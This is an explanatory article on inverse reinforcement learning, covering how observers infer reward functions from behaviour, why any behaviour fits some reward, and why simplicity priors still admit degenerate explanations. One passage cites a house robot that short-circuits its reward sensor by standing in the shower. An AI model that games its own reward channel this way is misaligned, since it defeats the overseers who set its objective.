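# Defining an agent so that inverse reinforcement learning does not infer strange preferences

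## What does inverse reinforcement learning take an agent to be?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that aims to infer what someone wants from what they do. Engineers use it to teach machines tasks that people perform well but struggle to describe precisely, such as driving in traffic. Economists and biologists use closely related methods to study how people and animals choose. IRL represents what the observed person or animal wants as a *reward function*, a rule that gives every situation a score.

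Every inverse reinforcement learning method has to assume something about how wants lead to behaviour, and a careless assumption produces strange results. For example, a woman with a tremor might reach for a glass of water and spill some because her hand shakes. A method that assumes people always do whatever serves their wants best cannot treat the shaking as unwanted. It will infer a reward function that assigns value to shaking or spilling, or one under which all her possible actions were equally good. A robot built to serve that reward function might shake the glass for her. To infer that she wanted a drink, the method needs a definition of an agent that separates what she was trying to do from the effects of her tremor, and a recording of her movements does not show that difference.

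### Rewards, policies and values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward function and a program searches for behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Both describe the world as a *Markov decision process*, whose parts can be illustrated with a small flat.

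A man lives in a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a study, and the hall connects the other two rooms. The rooms are the *states*. His *actions* in each room are to stay or to walk through a door. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. Here his actions always succeed, so every probability is 0 or 1. The word "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state. His policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there. Suppose his reward function gives the kitchen 1 and the other rooms 0.

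Rewards add up over time, but later ones count for less. A reward one step away is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, and a reward two steps away by γ². The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the man can expect from that state onwards. If γ is 0.9, staying in the kitchen for ever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The hall is one step from the kitchen, so its value is 9. The study has a value of 8.1.

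The same arithmetic gives the value of a single action. This value, written Q(s, a), is the total he can expect if he takes action a in state s and then follows his policy. In the hall, Q is 9 for walking to the kitchen, 8.1 for staying put and 7.29 for walking to the study. His policy is *optimal* for this reward function because, in every room, the action it prescribes has the highest Q.

### The inverse problem

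Suppose that an observer knows the layout of the flat, has watched the man move about, and wants to infer the scores. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the general form of this problem. The observer has a model of an agent's environment and measurements of the agent's sensory inputs and of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances. The task is to find the reward function that the agent is optimizing. This assumes that there is an agent and that it is optimizing something, and the task has no answer if either assumption is false.

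In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms and named two uses for them. One is to discover the reward function behind a natural system's behavior, with bee foraging and birdsong as the usual examples. The other is apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a task from someone who does it well.

An apprentice could also copy the man's policy, which is enough for some purposes but fails when the surroundings change. If someone locks the door between the hall and the kitchen and opens another between the study and the kitchen, an apprentice that copied the old policy keeps walking into the locked door. The reward function still holds, and a program that has it can compute the new route. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the subject, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the "most succinct,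 robust, and transferable definition of the task" and gives this as the main reason for doing IRL.

Inferring a reward function can also let a learner outperform the demonstrator. If the learner can distinguish the demonstrator's mistakes from their preferences, it can act on the preferences without repeating the mistakes. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) report policies that clearly outperformed the demonstrator's own, as measured by the demonstrator's preferences.

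Both advantages depend on having found the right reward function, but imitation does not. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, without ever recovering that function. A strange inference can therefore go unnoticed while the program repeats familiar behaviour in familiar surroundings. It does damage when someone uses the inferred reward to plan for a new situation or to correct the teacher.

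### Exact optimality

To get from behaviour back to reward, an observer needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent would act if it had a given reward function. Ng and Russell used the strictest one: the agent's policy is optimal. They proved that this holds exactly when, for every alternative action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P holds the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, Pₐ holds those under the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the list of state values, so the condition requires that the agent's action never leads, on average, to a less valuable next state than the alternative would.

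Many reward functions pass this test. In the flat, the man's policy is optimal if the kitchen scores 1 and the other rooms 0. It is still optimal if the hall scores 0.5 or −5 instead, so we can't tell from his behaviour whether he likes the hall or hates it. It is even optimal if every room scores 0, because every policy is then equally good, so any behaviour fits at least one reward function. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue and chose among the candidates by rule of thumb. They looked for rewards that put the largest gap between the agent's action and the next best one, capped the size of the rewards, and added a penalty that pushes the rewards of most states towards zero. This gives a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But the rules only favour clear-cut and sparse explanations, and a person's real wants may be neither.

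Assuming exact optimality also leads to strange inferences when behavior is inconsistent. If the woman with the tremor sometimes spills and sometimes doesn't when reaching from the same starting position, both movements must be among her best options, which implies that she is indifferent between a wet table and a dry one. Researchers who worked with real recordings needed a model in which the agent could make mistakes.

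### Noisy choice

The usual remedy is to let better actions be more likely without making them certain. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available to the agent in state s, and Q* is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. The number β measures how strongly the agent favors higher-value actions. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows its behavior approaches exact optimality.

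Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a similar rule in a different way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described a driver's route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and took the route's reward to be a weighted sum of these. Abbeel and Ng had proposed that a good model should reproduce the average features of the observed routes. Many distributions over routes do this, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. When the outcomes of actions are certain, as on a road map, that distribution gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The exponential therefore comes from a cautious statistical principle rather than from evidence about how drivers choose routes.

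The inferred preferences depend on whether the model applies the exponential to whole routes or to single steps. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. Their model applies it to whole routes and gives each a probability of one third. A model that applies it at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, because the first junction offers only two options. If real drivers split evenly among the three routes, two thirds of them take the shared road. An observer who uses the junction-by-junction model with β at 1 will then infer that the shared road has an advantage of ln 2, about 0.69, even though the drivers consider all three routes equally good.

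The team tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips not used in training, the most likely route under their model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. These figures measure prediction, and Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of such work in transport research, that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences. They add that a reward which reproduces today's traffic may mislead a planner who wants to predict the effects of a toll or road closure.

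Economists have used the same mathematics for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, but they describe the agent differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) compares the two descriptions. In the economists' version, the agent always takes the best option, but which option is best depends partly on momentary shocks that observers can't see. In the maximum-entropy version, the agent values some randomness in its own behaviour for its own sake. Kang proves that, with the scales suitably matched, both agents produce exactly the same probabilities, so they can't be distinguished from any record of states and actions. Neither agent makes mistakes, although many people who use the formula interpret the randomness as error.

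### Bayesian inference over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), do read it that way. In their model the exponent carries a parameter, the counterpart of β, for the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to pick valuable actions. Their main change, though, was to stop looking for a single answer. In one of their examples an agent keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It might be after any of the three. The observer does better to keep all the candidates and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

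P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is the *prior*, the observer's belief about the reward function before seeing anything. Each other factor is the Boltzmann probability of one observed action, assuming R is the true reward function.

The prior makes explicit the assumptions that were implicit in Ng and Russell's rules of thumb. Ramachandran and Amir show that when the observer knows the complete policy and it is optimal, Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favors rewards close to zero for most states. An observer who thinks the agent is pursuing a few definite goals can choose a prior that favors extreme rewards, and an observer with no opinion can choose a flat prior.

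In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than the older algorithm. The simulated agents had either stopped learning a little short of the optimum or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Both kinds were nearly rational, so the simulations support the method for agents that almost fit its assumptions, but they did not test agents with a steady bias. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, whose own method generalises this one, call the Bayesian method's likelihood formula ad hoc and probably its weakest point. In exploratory runs, they also found that the answer depended heavily on the reward function the search started from.

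### What a 70 per cent choice reveals

A single repeated choice shows how much such a model can extract from behaviour. Every day a canteen offers the same two soups, lentil and tomato, and a regular customer takes the lentil on 70% of days. Nothing later depends on the choice, so the value of each option is simply its reward. Under the Boltzmann formula the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β × (reward of lentil − reward of tomato)). Taking logarithms gives

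β × (reward of lentil − reward of tomato) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The data fix this product. They do not fix its factors.

| β | Difference in reward | The customer on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | chooses carefully and slightly prefers lentil |
| 1 | 0.85 | lies between the careful and the careless chooser |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | chooses carelessly and strongly prefers lentil |
| −1 | −0.85 | prefers tomato and tends to choose against this preference |

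Observing another year of lunches would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, and therefore of the 0.85, but it would not help distinguish between the rows. The usual models exclude the last row by assuming that β is positive. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis handle the others by placing a prior on β, so the choice among them depends on how careful the observer expects people to be.

This matters because people are more careful about some choices than others. If β were the same for every choice a person makes, it would matter little, since the scale of a reward function is arbitrary and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy. But suppose the customer also picks one of two pension plans 70% of the time, after much more thought. An observer who uses one β for both decisions will infer that the choice of soup matters to this person exactly as much as the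 choice of pension.

The formula also implies that, for any positive β, the action an agent takes most often is the one it values most. Rare, random slips therefore do little harm to the inference, but regular ones do a lot. If the woman's hand shakes on nine reaches out of ten, and the observer counts shaking and not shaking as her two options, the observer will infer that she values shaking more than not shaking, by (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β.

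### What the method takes for granted

All of these models start from somebody's decision that the thing being observed is an agent. Arora and Doshi's (2021) survey describes the standard approach as ascribing a Markov decision process to the interaction between an agent and its environment. But one can ascribe such a process to a falling stone as easily as to a driver. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers across the field concentrate on modelling environments and give much less attention to modelling agents. In practice, researchers tend to decide whether they are observing an agent while cleaning the data. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of the taxi trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic before they inferred anything, and a trip that goes in circles hardly looks like an attempt to get somewhere.

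The observer must also decide what counts as part of the agent and what counts as part of its environment. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal posted online, points out that researchers often don't specify how raw observations become a record of human actions. For the woman with the tremor, this step determines which preferences the observer infers. If the observer counts each movement of her hand as an action, it has to infer a motive for the shaking. If it counts only her decision to reach as an action, and treats her arm as part of the environment with its own transition probabilities, it can attribute the shaking to the environment and infer that she wants water.

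Choices reveal little about an agent's preferences unless we know the alternatives. A driver who never crosses a certain bridge may dislike it, not know about it, or have found it closed. Tran and colleagues note that an analyst does not see which routes a traveller considered, and that a flexible reward function can fit the effects of unavailable options and measurement errors as if they were preferences.

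The agent's beliefs matter just as much. If a man walks into the study because he thinks he left his sandwich there, he seems to prefer the study to an observer who knows the sandwich is in the kitchen. Russell's formulation included measurements of the agent's sensory inputs. The standard version, which uses a Markov decision process, omits them because it assumes the agent can see the true state. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) describes a way to infer beliefs as well, tested on simulated agents that had to catch fireflies in virtual reality. These agents still know the basic structure of the task and are uncertain only about its parameters.

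Finally, the observer has to specify how the agent's wants turn into actions. This includes setting the value of β and the discount factor. Most studies take the discount factor as known, and Zheng (2023) notes in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the field has paid little attention to it. Ramachandran and Amir further assume that the agent's policy does not change over time and that it never tries an action just to see what happens, which excludes anyone who is still learning. Later work combines all such assumptions into a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the planner is also unknown, the observer has to recover both it and the reward function from a single policy.

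## Why can any behaviour be read as the pursuit of some goal?

Suppose an observer knows that the agent's planner always picks the best action available, as Ng and Russell assumed, and has to infer only the reward function. This assumption alone does not rule out any behaviour, because every possible behaviour is the best way of pursuing some goal, and that goal is easy to construct.

### Two rewards that fit everything

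The simplest such goal is the *zero reward* from the flat example, under which every policy is optimal. An observer can reasonably dismiss it because it depends on exact ties. If a reward function is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two different paths tie for best is zero. Ng and Russell's preference for a wide gap between the chosen action and the next best also rules it out.

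An *indicator reward* has no ties. It gives 1 for each action that the agent's own policy prescribes and 0 for every other action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A *history* is the full record of what has happened up to a given moment, so the construction also covers agents whose behaviour depends on their past. With a discount factor of 0.9, the man in the flat receives a total discounted reward of 10 for doing what he does anyway. A single departure at the first step reduces this to 9, and any other departure also lowers the total, so his behaviour is the only optimal behaviour.

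The formula needs a correction when the process can end. Suppose the man's policy is to leave the flat for good at the third step. If he stayed, he would lose one point but could collect more at later steps, so leaving would no longer be best. We can fix this by scoring every step after he first deviates from the policy as 0.

Agents that choose at random have a trivial reward too. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that in the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities always works as a reward function. The canteen customer who takes lentil soup on 70% of days gets a reward of ln 0.7, about −0.36, for lentil and ln 0.3, about −1.20, for tomato. The difference is the same 0.85 as before, and exponentiating the two rewards gives back 70% and 30%. This works for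 any policy, even an aimless one, that gives every action a nonzero probability.

### Coherence and the twitching robot

These constructions became important in a dispute about whether a very intelligent machine must have goals. The dispute starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then a *utility function* can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

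People who break these conditions can lose money to anyone who notices. Suppose the canteen adds pea soup, and a customer will pay 10 pence to swap lentil for tomato, another 10 to swap tomato for pea, and another 10 to swap pea for lentil. After three swaps the customer is back to the original soup and 30 pence poorer. *Coherence arguments* use losses like this to show that a sensible agent's preferences must be consistent.

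Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used them in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* to predict that a highly optimised machine would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. He argued that strong enough optimisation should remove every violation that people could easily spot. Many readers took the prediction to mean that such a machine would pursue goals in the world.

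Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this does not follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's argument that, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviour is not goal-directed, a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches because a random number generator controls its motors. The robot perfectly maximises the indicator reward for its exact sequence of twitches. If it breaks down mid-twitch, a utility function that gives 1 to breaking down at that moment fits just as well. Nobody can exploit the robot, since it has no preferences to trade on. The same would be true if it were intelligent, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no connection to its motors. By contrast, a machine that was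 trying to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply. One critic nicknamed the random robot's utility function the Texas sharpshooter, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

Most of the replies accept the construction but dispute its importance. Vanessa Kosoy, who has also proposed a definition of goal-directedness based on skill, argued that Shah had misread the purpose of coherence arguments. They start from an agent that already has goals and conclude that expected utility is the right way to model it, and were never meant to test whether something has goals. Kosoy agreed that calling a system a utility maximiser is an empty claim without further constraints. This defence of coherence arguments does not help an observer doing inverse reinforcement learning, who has to infer goals from behaviour.

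Wei Dai tried to give the claim some content by defining outcomes more coarsely. Under his definition, two complete histories count as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. No such process is likely to distinguish between a robot twitching in one random order and in another, so both orders belong to the same outcome, and no utility function over outcomes can single out the one that occurred. This rules out the indicator reward, but only because somebody has decided which differences matter. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who broadly agreed with Shah, replied to Dai that once the argument relies on facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments add little to it.

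Yudkowsky replies that a training process that grades a machine by its results will penalise it for going round in circles, even if some utility function over histories would justify the circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence makes goal-directed behaviour more likely even though it rules nothing out. Both may well be right about how machines develop, but an observer who has only a record of behaviour can find a utility function that fits it whether or not these pressures shaped the behaviour.

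### What a reward may refer to

No function that scores soups can explain the customer's three swaps, because tomato would have to score more than lentil, pea more than tomato, and lentil more than pea. A function that scores whole histories can explain them, since the customer may enjoy swapping. A function that scores states can also explain them if the observer describes the states in enough detail. The customer ends up 30 pence poorer and remembers three swaps, so the observer can treat having lentil soup at the end as a different state from having it at the start. No real choice ever recurs in exactly the same circumstances, so with detailed enough descriptions, no observed behaviour can reveal an inconsistency.

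If rewards can depend only on the current state, some behaviour is not strictly optimal under any reward function. Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and an agent can *stay* or *move* to the other state, with both actions always succeeding. We see the agent move at every step. Staying and moving earn the same immediate reward, so moving from A is strictly better only if B has the higher value, V(B) > V(A). Moving from B is strictly better only if V(A) > V(B), so no reward function can make moving strictly better in both states.

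The best we can do is a tie. If the agent always moves, then

V(A) − V(B) = (R(A) − R(B)) / (1 + γ)

so the two values are equal only when the two states have the same reward, and in that case every policy is optimal. "Always stay" fails for the same reason. The only policies that a reward on states can make strictly best are the two with a destination, which are to go to A and stay there, or to go to B and stay there.

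If the reward can also depend on the action, giving 1 for moving and 0 for staying makes "always move" the only optimal policy. A reward on states alone can do the same if we split each state in two, according to whether the agent has just arrived or was already there. So whether a reward on states can single out this policy depends on how the observer chose to describe the world.

Counting only rewards on fairly coarsely described states as goals would exclude goals that people really have. A sentry who paces between two posts has a purpose, although his behaviour is "always move". Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a whole great song. The state of the world at the final note may not show whether she played the rest, and she would not be satisfied with playing only that note while falsely believing she had played the whole song.

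### What Markov rewards can express

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually take a middle course and use a *Markov reward*, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied what such rewards can express. They imagine that Alice must convey a task to Bob, who maximises reward, by choosing a reward function. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies, or a ranking, possibly partial, of policies or of the paths that Bob might take.

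A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all earn the same total reward from the starting state and every other policy earns less. It expresses a ranking if the reward totals follow the same order. For each of the three types of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that expresses them. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

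One of their examples has two states with two actions in each. Alice accepts every combination of actions except taking the second action in both states. A shopper might follow a similar rule if she passes a bakery and then a chocolate shop every day and allows herself at most one treat. If buying at neither shop, only at the bakery and only at the chocolate shop are all optimal, then buying and not buying must be equally good at each shop, so buying at both must be optimal too. An observer who sees her follow all three patterns on different days, and assumes that she is exactly optimal for a Markov reward, will conclude that she would be just as happy to buy at both shops.

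Alice can avoid this problem by letting the acceptable policies earn different totals, provided that each earns more than the forbidden one. For the shopper, a reward of −1 per purchase is enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, the acceptable policies earn 0, −1 and −0.9, and buying twice earns −1.9. But this reward function implies that the shopper dislikes treats. The observer would do better to include in the state whether the shopper has already bought something.

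*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express the ranking of policies implied by three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Attitudes to risk are hard to express because a Markov reward ranks policies by their average total score, added up step by step. An investor who dislikes large swings in her final total cares about the spread as well as the average, and a Markov reward can't account for the spread unless the state records her total so far.

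These limits protect an observer less than one might hope, because they apply to sets and rankings of behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from a single policy. If that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, its indicator reward, which gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for the others, is a Markov reward. This reward makes the policy uniquely optimal, except for choices in states that the agent never reaches.

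### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even an observer who has the right idea of what an agent wants can't recover the exact numbers, because some changes to a reward function, such as rescaling all the rewards or adding the same number to each, don't change which behaviour is best. If each reward in the flat rises by 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, every value rises by 10 and the comparisons between actions stay the same. In Kang's example from the economists' model, a nonzero average in the agent's momentary shocks shifts every value equally and doesn't affect the choice probabilities.

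*Potential-based shaping* is a more general change. Choose any number c(s) for each state and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + c(s) − γ × (expected c of the next state)

Suppose c is 5 for the hall and 0 for the other rooms. The man gets a bonus of 5 whenever he acts in the hall, but any action that takes him into the hall or keeps him there carries a penalty of 4.5, which is the next step's bonus after discounting. Each penalty cancels the bonus that follows it. If he starts in the hall, he also keeps the first 5 whatever he does. The values of all his options in a given room therefore change by the same amount, so his best action stays the same.

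In the maximum-entropy model, the converse is also true if the discount factor and the scale are fixed. Every reward function that produces the same choice probabilities is then a shaped version of the true one, as van der Laan and colleagues explain. So if the model describes the agent correctly, even the trivial reward made from the logarithm of the choice probabilities is a shaped version of the true reward. An analyst can use it to calculate how much better one policy is than another without finding the true reward, as long as the environment stays the same.

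Scale does matter when someone adds one person's rewards to another's, as does an added constant when the agent can end the process. For example, if every step in a maze has a reward of -1, the best plan is to get out quickly. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the best plan is never to leave.

Shaping matters when the environment's dynamics change. Suppose again that someone locks the door between the hall and the kitchen and opens another between the study and the kitchen. If the man pushes at the locked door, he stays in the hall, but the shaped reward still gives him 5 with no deduction, because that action used to take him out of the hall. Pushing for ever earns 50, while walking through the study to the kitchen earns 13.1. Under the original reward, pushing earns nothing and the walk earns 8.1. A robot that used the shaped reward to advise him would therefore tell him to keep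 pushing, even though the best action in every room was the same under both reward functions before the doors changed.

This would not happen if the deduction depended on the room he actually ends up in, because the bonuses and costs would then cancel under any layout. But his behaviour in the old flat fits both versions equally well, so the observer needs another reason to choose between them. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action in each state, for example by assuming that not buying the product on offer is worth zero. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the subject can guide this choice.

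An indicator reward is no better than the shaped one. It gives 1 for walking towards the old kitchen door, wherever that door now leads, so a program that maximises it does exactly what the apprentice who copied the old policy did. The observer gains nothing by restating the behaviour as a reward function.

An agent therefore cannot be defined as anything whose behaviour fits some reward function. If rewards may refer to actions or histories, the twitching robot qualifies, and the woman with the tremor counts as wanting her hand to shake. If they may refer only to coarse states, the pacing sentry no longer qualifies, but a falling stone still does, since its path fits a reward for being lower down. When the planner is also unknown, the same trivial explanations remain, and the behaviour also fits an agent that has the opposite goal and always does the worst it can at it. A definition has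 to specify which of the fitting explanations count. Simplicity is an obvious candidate for the criterion, because "he wants to be in the kitchen" takes only seven words, while the indicator reward for a million random twitches takes about as long to write down as the twitches themselves.

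## Why does preferring the simplest explanation not remove the strange preferences?

An indicator reward needs a long description only when the behaviour has no pattern. Suppose a driver in a city with a million junctions always takes the shortest route home. The sensible explanation is that she wants to get home and takes the shortest route. Her indicator reward can also be described briefly, by saying that she wants to make exactly the turns that someone who wanted to get home by the shortest route would make. This description is only slightly longer than the sensible explanation, however many junctions the city has.

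In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a shortcut of this kind exists for any behaviour, in any reasonable programming language. They also argued, but did not prove, that for real people the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones. If both claims are right, an observer who always picks the simplest explanation will pick a strange one.

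### Planners and decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy π, meaning what the person would do in every state. The observer must then infer the person's reward function R and planner p. The planner can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of the policy if p(R) = π.

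Suppose a man follows the "always move" policy, and the two states are his desk and his front door. He gets up to check that the door is locked, goes back to his desk, and repeats this all day. A sensible decomposition is that he wants to be at his desk and has a compulsion to check the door. His reward function gives 1 for staying at the desk or going back to it, and 0 for anything else. His planner picks the action with the higher reward when he is at the door, but makes him get up from the desk whatever the rewards are.

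Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p return π for every reward function. This p counts as a planner because the definition allows any function.

An observer who starts out thinking all planners equally likely, whatever the reward, learns nothing about the man's reward function by watching him. Suppose each of the four scores (for staying or moving, at the desk or at the door) can only be −1, 0 or 1. There are then 81 reward functions and four deterministic policies, and a planner assigns one of the policies to each reward function. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of all possible planners turn it into "always move", so seeing the man always move does not change how likely the observer thinks each reward function is.

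His behaviour does rule out some combinations. For example, if he always does what is best for him, he can't have a strong preference for staying at the desk. Armstrong and Mindermann find the same either-or pattern in an earlier experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred preferences among restaurants while allowing for six kinds of planner. One result was that the agent either made very noisy choices or failed to foresee its own temptations. The experiment worked fairly well, but none of its six planners aimed at the opposite of what the agent wanted.

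### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a robot has watched the man and now has to act on his behalf, perhaps in new surroundings. Its *regret* is the value he loses because the robot follows its policy instead of the best one for his true reward function.

Let R be the reward function with the largest gap, G, between the values of the best and worst policies. Under R, the robot's policy has a value v between the worst and the best. If R is the man's true reward function, the robot loses (best − v). If his true reward function is −R, the order of all policies flips and the robot loses (v − worst). These losses add up to G, so at least one is G/2 or more. Both R and −R fit the man's behaviour, by the theorem above. So whatever the robot does, some reward function fits everything it has seen and implies that it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

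This bound comes from a different problem, studied in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), in which a robot observes its own reward through a faulty sensor. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and gives the highest possible reading. If the robot knows nothing about possible faults, it can't tell whether the wrong reading is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. The proof matches every possible reward function with its mirror image and with a fault that hides the swap, so the robot observes the same thing in both cases. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted it, pointed out that an unknown planner has the same role as an unknown fault and saw little novelty in the new theorem.

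*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a two-state example. A robot knows that one state is worth 1 per step and the other 0, but it doesn't know which is which. If it settles in either state, it may get nothing. Its best worst-case strategy is to alternate between them forever, which loses half of the attainable value.

The bound describes the worst case and does not measure how likely that case is. Someone who knows that most people with desk jobs would rather sit than pace can reasonably guess that a particular desk worker would too. But it is unclear how an observer who has only the behaviour could get such knowledge. The usual answer is to prefer simple hypotheses, and this does avoid the conclusions of many theorems of this type.

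### Three degenerate decompositions

We need two more planners to describe the decompositions that a preference for simplicity would have to rule out. The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The negative of a planner p, written −p, takes the actions under reward R that p would take under −R, so the negative of the greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The table shows the three degenerate decompositions of "always move" beside the sensible one.

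| | Indifferent pair | Own-behaviour pair | Reversed own-behaviour pair | Sensible pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | moves whatever the reward | takes the highest reward | takes the lowest reward | leaves the desk whatever the reward; at the door, takes the highest |
| Desk, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Desk, move | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Door, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door, move | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

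All four pairs produce the same pacing, but a robot that tried to maximise the man's reward would treat him differently under each. With the sensible pair, it would keep him at his desk, perhaps by showing him that the door is locked. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives him a total discounted reward of 10. With the own-behaviour pair, it would keep him walking, which gives him 4.74 if he starts at the desk. With the reversed own-behaviour pair, it would hold him wherever he was, including at the door. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything for him.

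The sensible pair also has a reversed version, in which the man dislikes his desk and walks back to it from the door because he always picks the worst option there. A robot that inferred this version would keep him away from the desk permanently, an outcome worth 0 to him.

### Why the strange explanations are short

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language. A common way to turn Occam's razor into a prior is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of description length.

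Armstrong and Mindermann build the degenerate pairs from a few *basic operations*:

- run a planner on its reward function to get a policy
- turn a policy into a planner that returns this policy whatever the reward
- turn a policy into its indicator reward
- attach the zero reward to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function
- put a minus sign in front of both planner and reward

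Each planner takes only a few lines of code in an ordinary language. The greedy planner, for example, needs a loop over the actions, a comparison, and a variable to store the best action so far.

Any decomposition of the man's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward, and running the planner on the reward gives the policy "always move". Pairing the zero reward with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns this policy gives the indifferent pair. Pairing the greedy planner with an indicator reward built from the policy gives the own-behaviour pair, and negating both parts of that pair gives its reversal. The short form of the driver's indicator reward was built in the same way, by adding a few words to the sensible explanation.

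A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these recipes adds more than c bits to the length of a pair. Suppose the shortest decomposition of a person's whole behaviour is a billion bits long, and c is 500. Applying the recipes to that decomposition gives the three degenerate pairs, each at most 1,000,000,500 bits long. The degenerate pairs are therefore always within c bits of the minimum, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7. By their Proposition 8, any decomposition also has a reversed twin within c bits of its own length, since adding two minus signs turns either one into the other.

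A hypothesis that is close to the shortest can still be much less probable than the shortest. If every extra bit halves the probability, a hypothesis that is 500 bits longer is 2⁵⁰⁰ times less likely. So if the sensible pair happened to be the shortest, Occam's razor could still favour it over the indifferent and own-behaviour pairs by an enormous margin. Physics has the same kind of strange hypotheses. We can explain any history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that this exact history then happens, and by borrowing the real laws we can make this only slightly longer than the real explanation. Yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. Proposition 7 therefore refutes Occam's razor only if the sensible pair is also a good deal longer than the minimum.

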